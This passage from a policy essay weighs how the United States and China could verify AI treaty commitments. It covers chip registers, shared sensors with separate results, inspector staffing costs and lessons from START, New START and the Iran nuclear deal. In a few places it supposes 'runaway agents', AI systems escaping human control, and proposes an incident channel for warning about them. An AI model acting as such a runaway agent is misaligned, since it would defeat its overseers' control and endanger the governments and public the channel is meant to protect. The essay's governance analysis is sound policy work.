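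The misuse and stability aims are hardest to combine between the United States and China, because each government may regard the other as a likely thief. The US government could use a chip register to reassure Beijing about American training runs, but it could also use the register's Chinese entries to enforce export controls. According to The Straits Times, Beijing has objected to measures that could restrict its ability to catch up. It would have little reason to report its chips accurately if doing so helped the United States cut off its supply.

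The register could serve stability only if the United States promised not to use Chinese declarations for export enforcement. This would put stability ahead of preventing misuse, and American officials would have to find smugglers through their own customs and sales records. China might not believe the promise, since those officials would still know what the declarations said. A more credible arrangement would be to tell each government only the total number of chips and whether their locations matched the declaration.

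The two governments have a stronger common interest in keeping weapons knowledge from terrorists and in warning each other about runaway agents. They could cooperate on both without agreeing on who may buy chips.

When a treaty pursues all three aims, the parties can therefore share the chip register, the site declarations, the workload checks and a basic form of incident notice. They should keep custody and most capability testing in national hands and exchange only verdicts. Research inspection works against the other two aims, so it belongs in the system only if the parties have agreed to a pause with a low limit. Even the shared part would require governments to accept less secrecy about where their chips are, less detail about their rival's models, and a compute limit high enough to check.

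### Who has inspected past treaties?

The aims also require different numbers of countries to take part. A training limit agreed by the United States and China would cover the leading developers, but rules against misuse would have to cover every country that received dangerous weights.

The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026) at Uppsala University has a database of 128 such agreements. In April 2026, about 60 arms control professionals, early-career researchers and graduate students spent two days using it to draw lessons for AI. They worked in more than 20 teams (Alva Myrdal Centre, *AMC Data*). Their results come from quick studies of small samples, so the broad patterns deserve more weight than the exact figures.

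In *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, Leklem and Maheshwari examined 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. In bilateral treaties, the states inspected each other in 95% of cases, and international institutions supplied the inspectors in 4.9%. In multilateral treaties, institutions supplied the inspectors in 47.4% of cases. Institutions also used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspected each other. All ten clauses that forbade interference with national technical means and all seven bans on concealment were in bilateral treaties.

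*Trust but Quantify* (Miars, Riley and colleagues) scores 31 agreements from 0 to 100 on how intensive their verification is. The score covers six features, including how many mechanisms an agreement has, how much access inspectors get and whether inspections begin automatically. Treaties on high-risk weapons scored 13.97 points higher on average than those on low-risk weapons. The 1991 START treaty scored highest, at 58.69, and the Biological Weapons Convention scored 18.82.

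Miars and colleagues conclude that politics explains the exceptions better than danger does. In their view, verification was strongest where both sides had an equal incentive and ability to demand it. This fits the American-Soviet treaties well but the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran poorly. That agreement ranked fourth, with a score of 48.82, even though it involved seven countries and placed the nuclear limits and inspections on Iran alone. The score measures how a treaty was designed, so a high score does not prove that the inspections worked or lasted.

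Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, in *Who Watches?*, likewise find that the number of parties to a treaty best predicts who inspects. They recommend starting with bilateral oversight of AI laboratories while preparing a multilateral institution for later. Leklem and Maheshwari would start with a new international organisation for a multilateral treaty. It would continuously monitor power grids, chip exports and cloud services, and unusual readings would automatically trigger inspections, so no government would have to accuse another. Automatic triggers would help when a suspected government had a powerful ally, but they could also send inspectors to many innocent sites.

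The two recommendations are compatible if they apply to different aims. The United States and China could inspect each other's largest training runs, as Washington and Moscow inspected each other's missiles. An international body could audit how every holder of a dangerous model protects its weights, without receiving the records of the American and Chinese training runs.

### One agency, shared sensors or separate treaties

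Governments could organise verification in three ways. One agency could collect all the evidence and judge compliance with every rule. They could install shared sensors but write separate rules on who receives which result. Or they could sign separate treaties, each with its own inspectors and equipment.

The common-sensor design depends on dividing the treaty into narrow questions. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Chinese and Western researchers, takes this approach. It examines how to turn governance goals into concrete claims that can be checked, and discusses oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification as three complementary ways to do this. Judging by the names, oversight relies on people with authority to examine a developer, proof on technical evidence such as cryptographic records, and infrastructure on the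 chips and data centres.

The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) divides the field somewhat differently, with separate categories for software that creates audit trails, hardware, and whistleblower protections. Either scheme suggests that no single method will suit every component. A chip register relies mainly on infrastructure, workload checks can use proof, and a safety case needs human judgment. Shih and colleagues caution that the mechanisms vary in maturity and that practical arrangements will require more research, testing, and talks with authorities and industry.

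MIRI's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* shows how shared sensors might work. Network equipment would record the evidence once, and a separate system would evaluate it. The same records could show whether chips were training a model or answering users, and whether a data centre was running only approved models. But Amodo notes that some verification tools can check several rules while others can check only a single claim. The network equipment could not replace guards around the weights or a test of a model's knowledge of pathogens.

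Suppose a company declares a run of 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Its government tells the rival the size and starting date, and the verification system later confirms both. A safety panel learns whether the company ran the code the panel had approved. A security auditor learns whether any unexplained data left the site. All three checks use the same records, but each party receives only its own results.

| | One agency with one data pool | Common sensors, separate results | Separate treaties and inspectors |
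|---|---|---|---|
| **Leakage** | High, since one break-in may expose everything | Low for each answer, but officials can combine answers | Lower for each archive, but more visitors enter each site |
| **Cost** | Low once the agency exists | High to develop, then low for each new rule | High, because equipment and experts are duplicated |
| **Speed** | Quick to compare evidence, perhaps slow to decide | Quick for agreed questions, slow for new ones | Varies, and warnings may not reach the other inspectors |
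| **If one agreement collapses** | All the checks may stop | The others can continue if the sensors stay on | The others can continue, unless the quarrel affects them too |

The main disadvantage of pooling the data is that some records are much more dangerous together. A thief who knew where a new model was stored, what it could do and which guards had failed their last audit could plan a theft that would be impossible to plan from any one of those records. Pooling does not necessarily increase the average number of secrets lost, because three separate archives would give thieves more places to rob, although each theft would yield only part of the information.

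Officials could combine the results in the common-sensor design too. If one American official receives the dates of Chinese runs and another receives the security audits, the US government has both. The rules would have to limit what all of a government's officials could learn together. The most sensitive results should go only to the inspected state or to a body that releases a joint verdict.

*Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* offers some evidence that such a system could find support in China. In it, Dong, a scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, calls for records that reveal tampering and that developers do not control alone, and argues that cryptography can prove what happened without exposing a model's weights or data.

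Separate treaties would compete for the same few experts, although they look cheapest at the start because each can begin with simple methods. Leklem and Maheshwari report that international arms inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons has about 100 inspectors. If an AI treaty needed 100 inspectors and paid each $500,000, their salaries would cost $50 million a year. Three separate treaties would need $150 million, ten times the budget of the main American testing agency.

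How quickly governments respond to a violation depends more on how they make decisions than on how many agencies they create. The joint commission under the 1991 START treaty met several times a year and decided by consensus, according to Wasil and colleagues' study of arms agreements. That was fast enough for missiles, which take years to build. In the example above, the 2,000 hidden chips could finish a run of 10²⁴ FLOP before the commission's next meeting. Shared sensors could detect a discrepancy in a declared data centre within hours, but somebody would still need the authority to act on it before everyone agreed.

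### When one agreement fails

Two recent failures show why it matters who controls the inspectors. After the United States withdrew from the Iran nuclear agreement in 2018, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency continued their work and confirmed that Iran was at first still complying. The New START treaty had no such independent agency. Russia stopped American inspections in August 2022 and suspended its participation in February 2023, citing Western support for Ukraine. In June the United States cancelled the visas of Russian inspectors. Both countries said they would keep to the treaty's limits on nuclear weapons, but they could no longer inspect each other's forces.

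An independent agency can therefore outlast the political bargain behind its work. It would be less secure if its members put all their AI rules in one treaty, because a government that rejected one rule might leave the whole system. Domestic opposition can cause the same problem before the treaty takes effect. The Alva Myrdal Centre cites the 2013 Arms Trade Treaty, which the United States signed but never ratified, and which President Trump disowned in 2019. If the whole system depended on one ratification, senators who objected only to the misuse rules could also block the warnings about training runs.

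Separate treaties protect against this only if governments keep their disputes apart. Russia ended nuclear inspections because of a war unrelated to missile counts, and China might likewise stop all AI inspections during a crisis over Taiwan. Three treaties between the same two rivals could therefore fail together.

Governments can still preserve staff and equipment. The United States created its On-Site Inspection Agency in 1988 to carry out the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. The agency later took on START inspections, and its successor took on New START inspections, so the United States did not have to train a new corps for each agreement. Shared AI sensors could stay in place in the same way if each agreement separately authorised their use. When one agreement ended, the evaluation system would stop running the checks for that agreement and continue running the others. The inspected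 state could still unplug the equipment, but everyone would notice, and it would lose its ability to prove compliance with the agreements it wanted to keep.

On balance, shared sensors with separate results are the best way to verify American and Chinese training runs. They would reveal less than a single data pool and cost less than duplicate inspections. But nobody has yet tested the equipment at full scale, and the advantage would disappear if the sensors were easy to deceive. Security audits and tests for weapons knowledge are better handled separately, because more countries must take part and fewer people should see the evidence.

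Governments can start before the equipment is finished. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification*, Baker recommends that they first build an incomplete system, with the legal powers and precedents to close its gaps quickly once they have the political will. They could begin with chip totals, declarations of the largest sites and a few practice inspections. This register would be too inaccurate to verify a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, but it could support a warning agreement such as Daley's, in which advance notice matters more than catching every small run.

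The incident channel should have its own legal basis from the start. If it were part of the inspection treaty, a government that expelled the inspectors would also cut off the channel it needed to explain a runaway agent. Triolo thinks the channel could remain useful during high tension if the two sides protected the sensitive information passed through it.
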